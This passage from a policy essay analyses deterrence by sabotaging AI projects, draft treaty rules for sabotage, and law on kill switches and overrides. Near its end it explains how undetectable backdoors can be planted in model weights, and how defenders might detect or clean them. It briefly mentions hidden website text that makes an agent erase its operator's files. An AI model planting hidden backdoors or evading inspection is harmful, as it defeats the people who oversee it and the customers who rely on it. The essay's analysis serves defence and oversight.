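Now suppose a state that holds back will sabotage a rival that races, and sabotage works 80% of the time. If it works, the balance of power survives, but the racer has wasted an investment worth 2 and ends up with 4. Sabotage lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 whether or not it works. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, and its rival's is 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8. If both race, assume their attacks slow them equally and lower each state's payoff by 1.

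| Sabotage works 80% of the time | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.8, 5.2 |
| **A races** | 5.2, 3.8 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Nobody races, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

This depends heavily on how well sabotage works. The agreement to hold back fails once the success rate drops below two-thirds, because either state can then gain by racing alone. At a 30% success rate, a lone racer expects a payoff of 8.2 and its rival 0.8, and both states go back to racing.

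Deterrence also depends on how much a sabotaged racer loses. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, objected that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the example, removing the wasted investment leaves a sabotaged racer with 6. Racing alone is then worth 6.8 even if sabotage works 80% of the time, and a state would hold back only if sabotage never failed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would also have to spend heavily on defences, and would reveal its hostile intentions by doing so. That helps their case, but relying on these extra losses implies that losing the project may not be enough of a deterrent.

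The threat must also be worth carrying out. Once A is racing, B gains 4.8 on average by attacking, before subtracting any losses the attack brings on B. If B expects to lose more than 4.8, it would rather give in, and A can ignore the threat. A 10% chance of a war in which B loses 50 would be enough, since that is an expected loss of 5.

An effective ban on sabotage could do the same thing. If the other parties punished violators so severely that the harm to B from attacking rose from 1 to 5, B would obey the ban, A would know it was safe to race, and the two states would return to the situation in the first table. Supporters of MAIM would therefore object to a ban that states obeyed.

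Supporters of keeping sabotage as a deterrent would expect a ban to do harm even if states ignored it, because the sabotage would continue without the measures meant to make it safer. A government that secretly kept its access to a rival's data centres could no longer discuss its red lines or its escalation ladder without admitting that it planned to break the treaty. Every unexplained failure would look like a treaty breach as well as a possible attack.

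Both objections assume that a state would want to race if it could get away with it. Suppose instead that a lone racer has a 50% chance of losing control of its system, which would leave everyone with 0. Racing alone is then worth 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so each state would hold back without any threat of sabotage, as long as it trusted the other to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A ban on sabotage would therefore do little harm if governments feared superintelligence itself and could verify each other's restraint, but much more if they feared only coming second.

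### Drawing and watching a red line

Critics of MAIM doubt that states could agree on when sabotage is justified. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI progress with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and visible in time to respond. AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

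Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation without human researchers. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. The same models that write ordinary software can also do AI research, and even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do. If this recursive development took only days or weeks, a rival might not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years.

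They add that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Similarly, Delaney points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the risk still restrains it. Such ambiguity may well make a government cautious, but it is less useful to the government making the threat, which must still decide when a slightly better model justifies an attack.

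Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks deterring the development of superintelligence is harder than deterring particular uses of military AI (*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, 2025). She observes that a state would have to make a clear threat about a capability nobody can yet describe, and find reliable signs that a rival was close to it. Private companies do most of the development, and their interests may differ from their government's. A threat also has to include reassurance, because a state that expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to comply. Still, she accepts that a credible threat to data centres, power supplies or access to chips might influence a rival.

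Those physical targets are easier to see than a model's abilities, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could hide data centres or spread the work among many smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can detect only through those inspections. Spying could reveal enough to support an initial threat without inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start that way.

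Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence, but states would have to forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI. The result would be closer to Barnett's coordinated halt than to MAIM.

### How soon a project recovers

Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. He also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. It probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in several makes and belong to several operators, who could switch off the power before an attack reached every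 chip.

In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, and people playing a game for a few hours may choose differently from real governments. The exercises still give some reason to doubt that sabotage works well enough to meet the two-thirds threshold in the payoff example.

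A delay can become a halt if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs 24 months of uninterrupted work and a rival sabotages it every eight months. If each attack destroys four months of progress, the project finishes after 40 months, but if each destroys eight, it never finishes. The attacker can therefore stop the project without destroying all of it, but must keep finding new ways in as the developer improves its defences.

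The value of a delay also depends on what the attacker does during it. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to American work could have closed the gap if China had kept working. A country without a serious AI programme of its own could not use a delay to catch up, and a country that did so would be racing too, so the delay would not preserve mutual restraint.

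Delaney raises the possibility that a rival that corrupted a training run, or merely claimed to have done so, might leave the developer unable to trust the finished model with military work. This could make covert sabotage more effective than the time lost suggests, but nobody has shown that a government would abandon a valuable model because of a claim it couldn't check.

### The risk of war

If covert sabotage only slows a project, the attacker may feel pressure to escalate. Abecassis thinks states relying on MAIM would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to outweigh the attraction of world dominance. Deterrence would then depend on punishment rather than on making the project fail, and he considers that much more dangerous.

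A state can also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines.

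The US government hasn't settled on either approach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that it work out how to respond to hostile acts such as the theft of model weights and the sabotage of AI infrastructure, and reports that no office is responsible for doing this. A policy of punishing such acts would help protect American companies but make MAIM less credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that frightened governments with poor information might attack early anyway, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would give them alternatives. They are probably right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But governments now treat training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to shift towards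 accepting sabotage in self-defence. That shift might also make it easier for governments to attack for bad reasons.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) views deterrence by sabotage more favourably than most critics do. It argues that a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI would probably be safer than an international arms race, though states could still build an AI system that nobody can control.

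Delaney has tried to estimate the chance that sabotage would work as a deterrent. He gives a 70% probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% probability that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is then about 25%. This estimate is rough, since raising each figure by ten percentage points would give 39% and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

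Abecassis's second figure may also be too low as a measure of deterrence, because it counts only delays caused by attacks, and a perfectly successful threat would never require an attack. He recognises that an American government that expected sabotage might choose not to race. The debate remains unsettled. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited the original paper and Abecassis's critique as differing views.

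### Sabotage to enforce a treaty

Several of these difficulties arise because MAIM doesn't require a treaty that defines forbidden AI projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two MIRI colleagues, defines such projects and allows states to sabotage them. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

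Under Article XII, a state could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was violating the agreement by working towards superintelligence, or was about to. These could include cyber operations, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. They would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

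The attacker would also have to identify its targets publicly, as soon as security allowed, and explain what would make it stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and would have to end it once the threat was gone. The other parties would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. Under these rules, sabotaging a training run would be closer to a public act of enforcement than to an unexplained failure, which answers part of the objection about mixed messages.

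The promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might decide that the attack was disproportionate and so not covered by the promise. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined, which would have promised nothing. It allows attacks on a country that has withdrawn if there is credible evidence of forbidden work. To withdraw, a country would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large AI clusters or make them permanently unusable.

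The drafters cite the UN Charter's right of self-defence to support attacking early. But the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disputed how far this lets a state act in advance. Even those who accept a broad right would find it difficult to apply to a large training run.

The limits on training also cover models that are not obvious attempts at superintelligence. MIRI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires states to presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained a similar model without permission could therefore expose its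 data centre to a lawful attack, even if it only wanted a better chatbot.

### Who would decide

A ban could exempt enforcement of this kind by forbidding states to disable each other's AI systems except to stop activities that a treaty prohibits, under conditions like those in Article XII. As with shared control, the ban would have to be a use ban. The exemption would also make sense only if the same states had agreed on what to prohibit. Otherwise, each government would write its own exception, and the ban would forbid very little.

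Under both drafts, a state that wanted to attack would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough, and an Executive Council would review the decision afterwards. In the MIRI agreement, the council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. If either attacked the other, it could block any finding against itself. A smaller country would have no seat, and so no veto, unless the two agreed to add it.

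The version on the book's website would have a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so a great power could lose the vote. The council could then call for sanctions, demand that the offender give up AI hardware, or recommend Protective Actions against it. This would restrain a government that cared about the other members' opinion. But none of these measures would restore the data centre, and Protective Actions would mean more sabotage.

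The alternative is to require the council's approval before an attack. The drafts already set short deadlines for disputes. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council calls for an inspection. A decision might take a week or two if the members agreed. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take months, the council would usually have time to decide. If it took days, as Abecassis fears, the rule would need an exception for emergencies, and the state that wanted to attack would declare the emergency itself.

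A compromise would let a state act alone only in ways that are easy to reverse, such as interrupting a training run, and require approval before it destroyed anything. A mistake would then delay an innocent developer but not destroy its data centre. However, a state would usually need prior access to the developer's systems to interrupt a run from abroad, so the treaty would have to allow preparations for sabotage in peacetime.

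## Can a law tell a forbidden override from a legitimate shutdown?

The MIRI draft treaty tries to distinguish lawful from unlawful sabotage by states. Computer-crime law already covers private attacks on AI systems, as it does attacks on any other software, so a new ban would matter only where that law is inadequate.

### What computer-crime law already forbids

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* reproduces in full. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This covers deleted weights and ruined firmware, and probably a model that has become too slow to use. Protected computers include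 those used in interstate or foreign commerce, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce.

A first offender can go to prison for up to ten years if the damage causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 within a year, interference with someone's medical care or a threat to public safety. An attack on a large AI data centre would probably cause more than one of these harms. If the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life.

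This offence requires the damage to be unauthorised, whereas the Act's lesser damage offences require the offender to have accessed the machine without authorisation. The difference matters for suppliers because a chip maker has its customers' permission to send firmware updates, but not to send one that ruins the chips. In 1996 a federal court in California let a medical-imaging company sue under the Act over disabling code that a vendor had put in a software update.

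European law uses a similar test. Directive 2013/40 requires EU member states to make it a crime to seriously hinder or interrupt an information system by tampering with its data, if this is done intentionally and "without right". Conduct is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it, or if national law doesn't permit it. This definition may not protect someone who runs a model on rented machines, because the cloud company owns them and could claim to have authorised its own interference.

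The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime also forbids interference "without right", but it isn't in force. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. At the start of September 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* listed 81 signatories but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. According to the database, another 14 countries signed that month and none ratified. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony in October 2025 and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. It had not signed by 29 September 2026.

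Countries can also narrow the convention when they join. Azerbaijan will punish tampering with data only if it results in serious harm, so deleting a model that the operator restores from a backup an hour later might not be a crime there.

Both the directive and the convention go a little way towards a capability ban, since they require states to punish people who make or sell tools for committing these crimes. But the maker must intend a crime, and a supplier that builds in a kill switch to enforce its own contracts usually doesn't.

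### When the person with the switch has permission

All three laws depend on authorisation, so they work well against intruders and badly against people who can authorise themselves or get someone else to authorise them. A supplier can write the permission into its contract, and a government can pass a statute granting it. The American Act also exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

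The Act also doesn't let anyone sue over the negligent design of hardware, software or firmware, so it offers no remedy against a manufacturer whose memory chips let another program corrupt a model. Its damage offences require someone to transmit something or access a computer, so they don't cover an authority that stops a chip by leaving a licence request unanswered.

### Electronic self-help

American lawyers argued about suppliers' kill switches a generation ago, calling their use "electronic self-help". Self-help means enforcing a debt without going to court first, as a lender does when it repossesses a car. In 1990, the software company Logisticon remotely disabled programs that ran Revlon's warehouses after Revlon withheld payment. Revlon said it couldn't ship goods for about three days. The companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon had the right to disable the software.

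The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law on software and online services, was supposed to answer such questions. A national body of state law commissioners wrote it in the hope that every state would adopt it. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, existing law already let suppliers use electronic shut-offs against customers who broke a contract, and UCITA restricted this right. The supplier had to get the customer's agreement to the term allowing a shut-off and give 15 days' notice, and a court could review the shutdown.

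Customers' lawyers thought 15 days' notice was far too short. The Association of Corporate Counsel pointed out that the notice first had to reach the right lawyer inside the company, who then had to understand the dispute, hire local counsel and get a hearing. In some parts of the country, the courts could not schedule a hearing that quickly.

The commissioners gave way in stages, banning self-help in mass-market sales in 2000 and altogether in 2002. A 2003 bill in the Nevada Legislature took the later approach, stating that "Electronic self-help is prohibited." Customers could not waive the protection in advance. A supplier that wanted to stop a customer from using its software would have to recover a physical copy peacefully or go to court, where it had a right to a quick hearing.

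Even this ban had a large exception. The same bill let a company that sold access to a system on its own machines cut off a customer without notice, either for a serious breach of contract or whenever the contract allowed it. Most people now use AI models through this kind of access, so the strictest form of UCITA would hardly have protected them. The bill also excused a supplier that stopped fulfilling its contract to obey a government order in good faith, even if the order later turned out to be invalid.

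UCITA failed politically. Only Maryland and Virginia enacted it, according to FindLaw. Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003) records objections from vendors' and consumers' advocates, and says that several states, including Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia, passed "bomb shelter" laws to block its enforcement there. On 31 July 2003 the commissioners withdrew their support, citing a lack of acceptance and widespread political opposition, according to LawJournalNewsletters' *Develoments of Note* (2003).

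Virginia's version was still in force in August 2026, and it is the closest thing to a working rule on kill switches. Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a supplier may not use self-help in mass-market transactions at all. With other customers, it may do so only on these conditions:

- The customer has agreed to the shut-off term separately. Agreeing to the contract as a whole isn't enough.
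- The supplier gives 45 days' notice to a person the customer has named, and describes the breach it complains of.
- The supplier has no reason to know that the shutdown will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders.

A court can forbid a shutdown even when the contract allows it, and must promptly consider a customer's request for such an order. The customer can recover its losses from a wrongful shutdown, sometimes including knock-on losses that the contract excludes.

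UCITA's defeat is weak evidence against its shutdown rules, because opponents also disliked much else in it. The drafters wrote a usable distinction between permitted and forbidden shutdowns, partly by covering only disputes in which a supplier believes that a customer has broken a licence. Rules of this kind don't address a supplier that disables a paying customer's system under government pressure, because that supplier isn't exercising a remedy for breach.

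### A right to compute and a duty to be able to stop

Some American legislators have instead tried to protect computing from the government. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, the first such law, requires any government restriction on privately owning computing resources, or on using them for lawful purposes, to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This resembles the strict test that American courts apply to restrictions on fundamental rights.

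The Act would make it harder for Montana to order a company to switch off a model. But it doesn't restrain suppliers, and a state law can't override a valid federal order. A Montana business that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have used the Act to get the model back.

A company could obey both a ban on overrides and the EU's AI Act. The Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Those people work for the organisation that uses the system, so the operator controls the stop button, and pressing it is not an override.

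Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If a customer is running that system and wants to keep it, disabling it is an override. A ban on overrides would therefore forbid some providers to do what the Act requires, unless it included an exception for such cases.

### Who ordered the Fable 5 suspension

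The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how little of the legal basis for an override may be public. Anthropic called the order an export control directive and reported that the government had cited national security authorities, but the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

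That account comes from the company, which was losing customers at the time. But the directive came from the Commerce Department, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The authority therefore came from export law, but neither Anthropic nor Greenberg Traurig identifies the statute. The most likely one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under Commerce's rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the directive reached Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary administrative procedure law, including its provisions for judicial review. A company could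 still bring a constitutional claim, but it would have fewer grounds to sue than it would against most federal agencies.

Virginia requires a supplier to give a business 45 days' warning before disabling its software in a licence dispute. The June suspension began without warning and lasted 18 days.

### Six cases

A simple ban might read, "No one may deliberately stop or severely impair an AI system against its operator's will." This wording turns the definition of an override into a prohibition. It rightly covers a hacker who wipes a model, but other cases are harder.

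If a chip needs a regular licence, as in Petrie's design, an authority can shut it down by letting the licence expire. A court might hold that this inaction doesn't "stop" a system. The Virginia Code's *Electronic regulation of performance* (2014) supports that reading. It lets a supplier build in an "automatic restraint" that ends use after an agreed period or number of uses. Refusing to prevent the restraint from operating, or to reverse its effect, doesn't count as an affirmative act, so the supplier needn't give the 45 days' notice. This is reasonable for a one-year software licence, since the customer knew what it was buying, but much less so for a chip that somebody has bought outright and that needs fresh permission every few days. The ban would have to cover refusing a permission that the system needs to keep running.

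Withholding a security update is different, because the system keeps running without it. If a criminal later exploits the flaw, the criminal is the one who overrides the system. Extending the ban to cover the supplier would require companies to maintain old products forever. But if the ban leaves suppliers out, a company under pressure from its government could deny updates to one foreign customer and wait for someone to attack. The customer might sue for breach of contract, but only if the contract promised updates.

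If a company runs its model on rented machines and stops paying, the cloud provider will suspend its account. Because the company is the operator and objects, the simple ban would force the provider to keep supplying computing for free. The law could treat the contract as consent, but standard terms often allow suspension for vague reasons, and small customers can't negotiate them. Virginia's requirement of separate agreement to the shut-off term would at least make customers notice it, though it would do little for those with no other provider to turn to.

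The Fable 5 case exposes two more gaps in the ban. Anthropic switched the models off itself, so the ban would have to cover compelling somebody else to act. The directive also named only foreign nationals, and officials could say they never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, so the ban would have to cover the foreseeable results of an order. With both changes, it would forbid every compulsory shutdown, including one under the AI Kill Switch Act against an agent that was killing people. An exception for lawful orders would permit too much, because it would allow the June directive as long as export law did.

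For throttling, the difficulty is defining "severely". Testing whether the system can still do the job its operator runs it for makes more sense than setting a percentage, because the same slowdown affects some systems more than others. If a supplier makes a model five times slower, a chatbot that used to answer in two seconds takes ten, which is irritating but tolerable. A system that used to warn a driver of an obstacle in a tenth of a second takes half a second, and at 30 metres per second the car travels another 12 metres in the added time.

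Apple has faced a similar dispute. In 2017 it admitted that software updates had slowed older iPhones with worn batteries, and said the slowing prevented sudden shutdowns. Customers sued, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and in 2020 Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement left open whether slowing a device that still works counts as damage.

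The simple ban would even outlaw a website notice telling AI agents to leave. If a visiting agent reads the notice and abandons its task, the site's owner has deliberately stopped an AI system against its operator's will. Website owners have made similar requests since 1994 through a file called robots.txt, which lists pages they want automated visitors to avoid. The law should plainly allow such notices.

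An exemption for people who control access to their own property would solve that, but the cloud provider would claim it too. Property law offers a way to distinguish the website owner from the cloud provider. A shopkeeper can ask a visitor to leave at once, whereas a landlord usually needs a court order to evict a tenant. An agent browsing a website is a visitor, and a company that rents machines to run its model is more like a tenant. The exemption should also cover only refusing access. Hidden text that made the agent erase its operator's files would be sabotage, and existing computer-crime law probably covers it.

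### Consent, concealment or due process

These repairs settle what counts as stopping a system, but not when stopping it is wrong. A law could forbid an override if the operator hadn't agreed to it, if somebody concealed it, or if the operator had no notice, no reasons and no prompt appeal to someone independent. The table applies each rule on its own, without the property exemption. The second column is a judgement about what a sensible law would do, and people who trust governments more may disagree about the June directive.

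| Case | Sensible result | Consent rule | Concealment rule | Due-process rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authority ignores a renewal request from a chip owner who has kept to the rules | Forbid | Allows, if the owner accepted licensing at purchase (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Forbids |
| A supplier ends security updates when the support contract ends | Allow | Allows | Allows | Allows, since nothing stops |
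| A cloud provider gives notice and then suspends a customer who hasn't paid | Allow | Allows, if the contract does | Allows | Allows, if the customer can get a quick hearing |
| A government orders a suspension without detailed reasons, as in June | Forbid | Forbids | Allows (wrong) | Forbids |
| A supplier secretly makes a paying customer's model five times slower | Forbid | Forbids, unless the contract permits it | Forbids | Forbids |
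| A website openly tells AI agents to leave | Allow | Forbids (wrong) | Allows | Forbids (wrong) |

The consent rule fails worst in an emergency, when the operator of a dangerous system may be the person least willing to agree to a shutdown. It gives the right answer on the June directive only because it forbids all such orders, good and bad. In ordinary business it permits too much, because a powerful supplier can get consent to almost anything by putting it in the standard terms.

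Concealment is a poor test of which acts to forbid. If the law banned only concealed interference, a hacker could legally wipe a data centre after announcing the attack. The law would also forbid some secrecy that most people would accept, such as a cloud company quietly slowing an account that it suspects of attacking others. Concealment works better as a test of what a supplier may build. A buyer who knows about a kill switch can refuse it, ask for a discount or keep spare machines, but can do none of this about a switch nobody has mentioned. A ban on hidden switches would address much of NVIDIA's complaint about backdoors and leave Petrie's published design legal.

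Due process handles these cases best if website visitors are exempt, but it is slow. Forty-five days is too long to wait when an agent has broken into another company's servers. The law could allow a short stop first and require the justification afterwards. For example, an official might have to give written reasons within 48 hours, and the order might lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. The Fable 5 directive ran until 30 June, but on that timetable it would have ended on 19 June unless the government had persuaded a judge that the jailbreak was dangerous.

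A judge helps only if he or she is independent and sees the evidence. Governments often keep national security evidence secret, and a court that hears only one side may approve nearly everything.

The rule is weakest across borders. Suppose an American court, after a careful hearing, approved an order disabling chips that a German hospital had bought. The chip maker could have argued its case at the hearing, while the hospital might have learned of the order only when its scanner software stopped. Requiring a German court's approval as well would protect the hospital, but it would also let Germany block the American government's control of chips that American companies had sold. The American government would be unlikely to accept that for the smuggled chips it most wants to stop.

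## Can hidden means of disabling a system be found?

Suppliers might accept a ban on hidden kill switches more readily than a broader capability ban, because they could keep any control they disclosed. But enforcing the ban would require showing that a product contains no undisclosed control, and inspectors who find nothing may have missed one. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence for some parts of a system than for others. Inspectors can read a program's source code, compare firmware with a reference copy and photograph a chip's circuits, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights the way they can read a program.

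### Backdoors in a model's weights

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that only the attacker can produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can find such a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved when a few insignificant digits are changed, and then sell that service to applicants. The same technique could make a model that reads scans miss a tumour. An attacker who could put triggers into enough inputs would effectively disable the model without switching it off.

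Their simpler construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The supplier adds a signature check that runs beside the model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model and gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model still passes accuracy tests. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

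This method can backdoor any classifier, but it guarantees secrecy only from testers who can't see the code and weights. An inspector who can see them might notice the signature check but still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the secret key.

Goldwasser and her co-authors therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights, the training data and the training program. It works in a simple kind of network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. For an input x, the network's answer is

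sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training sets the wᵢ. The supplier trains the network honestly but draws the gᵢ from a subtly different source, so that for a secret key k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, and the answer flips.

The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. Telling the difference means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems, so an efficient way to find these backdoors would also threaten that encryption.

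Proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not rule out tampering, because the supplier tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server follows the protocol. Two rival states could do this for a model they trained jointly. These methods would help much less with a commercial model whose supplier also chooses the training method. The supplier would also need considerably more computing power to prove that it had followed the rules than to train the model.

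### How far the theorem reaches

The hidden version of the backdoor applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which an ordinary pre-trained model doesn't have. Goldwasser and her co-authors also left open whether this backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that somebody without the key can fool the cosine network more effectively than the person who has the key.

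Other researchers have extended the result to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but reveals very little about how. This technique is far too slow to use in practice. Bogdanov and his co-authors avoid it, and their result covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses its input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. If the first layer compresses heavily, no test can reliably find the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. Anyone with the backdoor's key can change any input while barely changing the network's output, so a monitoring system could miss something it should have caught. Their demonstration used small pictures of clothing, a much simpler task than a chatbot handles.

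A developer could also use the same key to prove that it trained a model somebody else has copied, by showing that it knows the key. A ban on everything hidden in a model's weights would forbid this kind of ownership mark, but an exemption for ownership marks would also allow the backdoor.

Inspectors have a better chance of finding backdoors planted by poisoning the training data. In this attack, somebody adds examples to the training set that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that the model then has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training program and learn the rule too. If the attacker picks a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, the model cannot learn it either. Kaneko tested this on four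 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a random secret key that made it as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The defender still needs examples of triggers, which usually come from attack exercises or from studying past incidents. The proof also assumes that no one can tamper directly with the weights or the random numbers. It therefore helps against an outsider who plants text on the internet in the hope that a developer will train on it, but not against the developer, who is the main target of a ban on hidden switches.

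### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to remove hidden flaws from a model without finding them first, as handwashing removes germs that nobody can see. It starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits of the answer, and it is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 7 + 30, which is 37, and for 5 − 30, which comes to 75 because −25 and 75 differ by 100. The user then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12. Even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong, it will answer all three replacement questions correctly at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

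The trick works because, with addition, the user can replace one question with several random ones. The team proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that reading scans or writing software has that kind of structure, and the team calls its evidence preliminary.

A supplier can get around cruder treatments. Adding random noise to each input can mask a small trigger, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. Training the model a little further may not erase a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that a supplier can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. For a critical service, it may be more practical to run models from two unrelated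 suppliers and investigate when their answers differ, although this roughly doubles the cost.

### Which firmware is the device running?

Firmware is easier to check than a model, and engineers have good tools for showing that nobody has altered it. The most common one is signing:

1. The maker computes a hash of the firmware file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does.
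2. It signs the hash with a private key.
3. At the factory, it fixes the matching public key in the device.
4. When the device starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. That piece checks the next one, and so on. The device refuses to run anything that fails.

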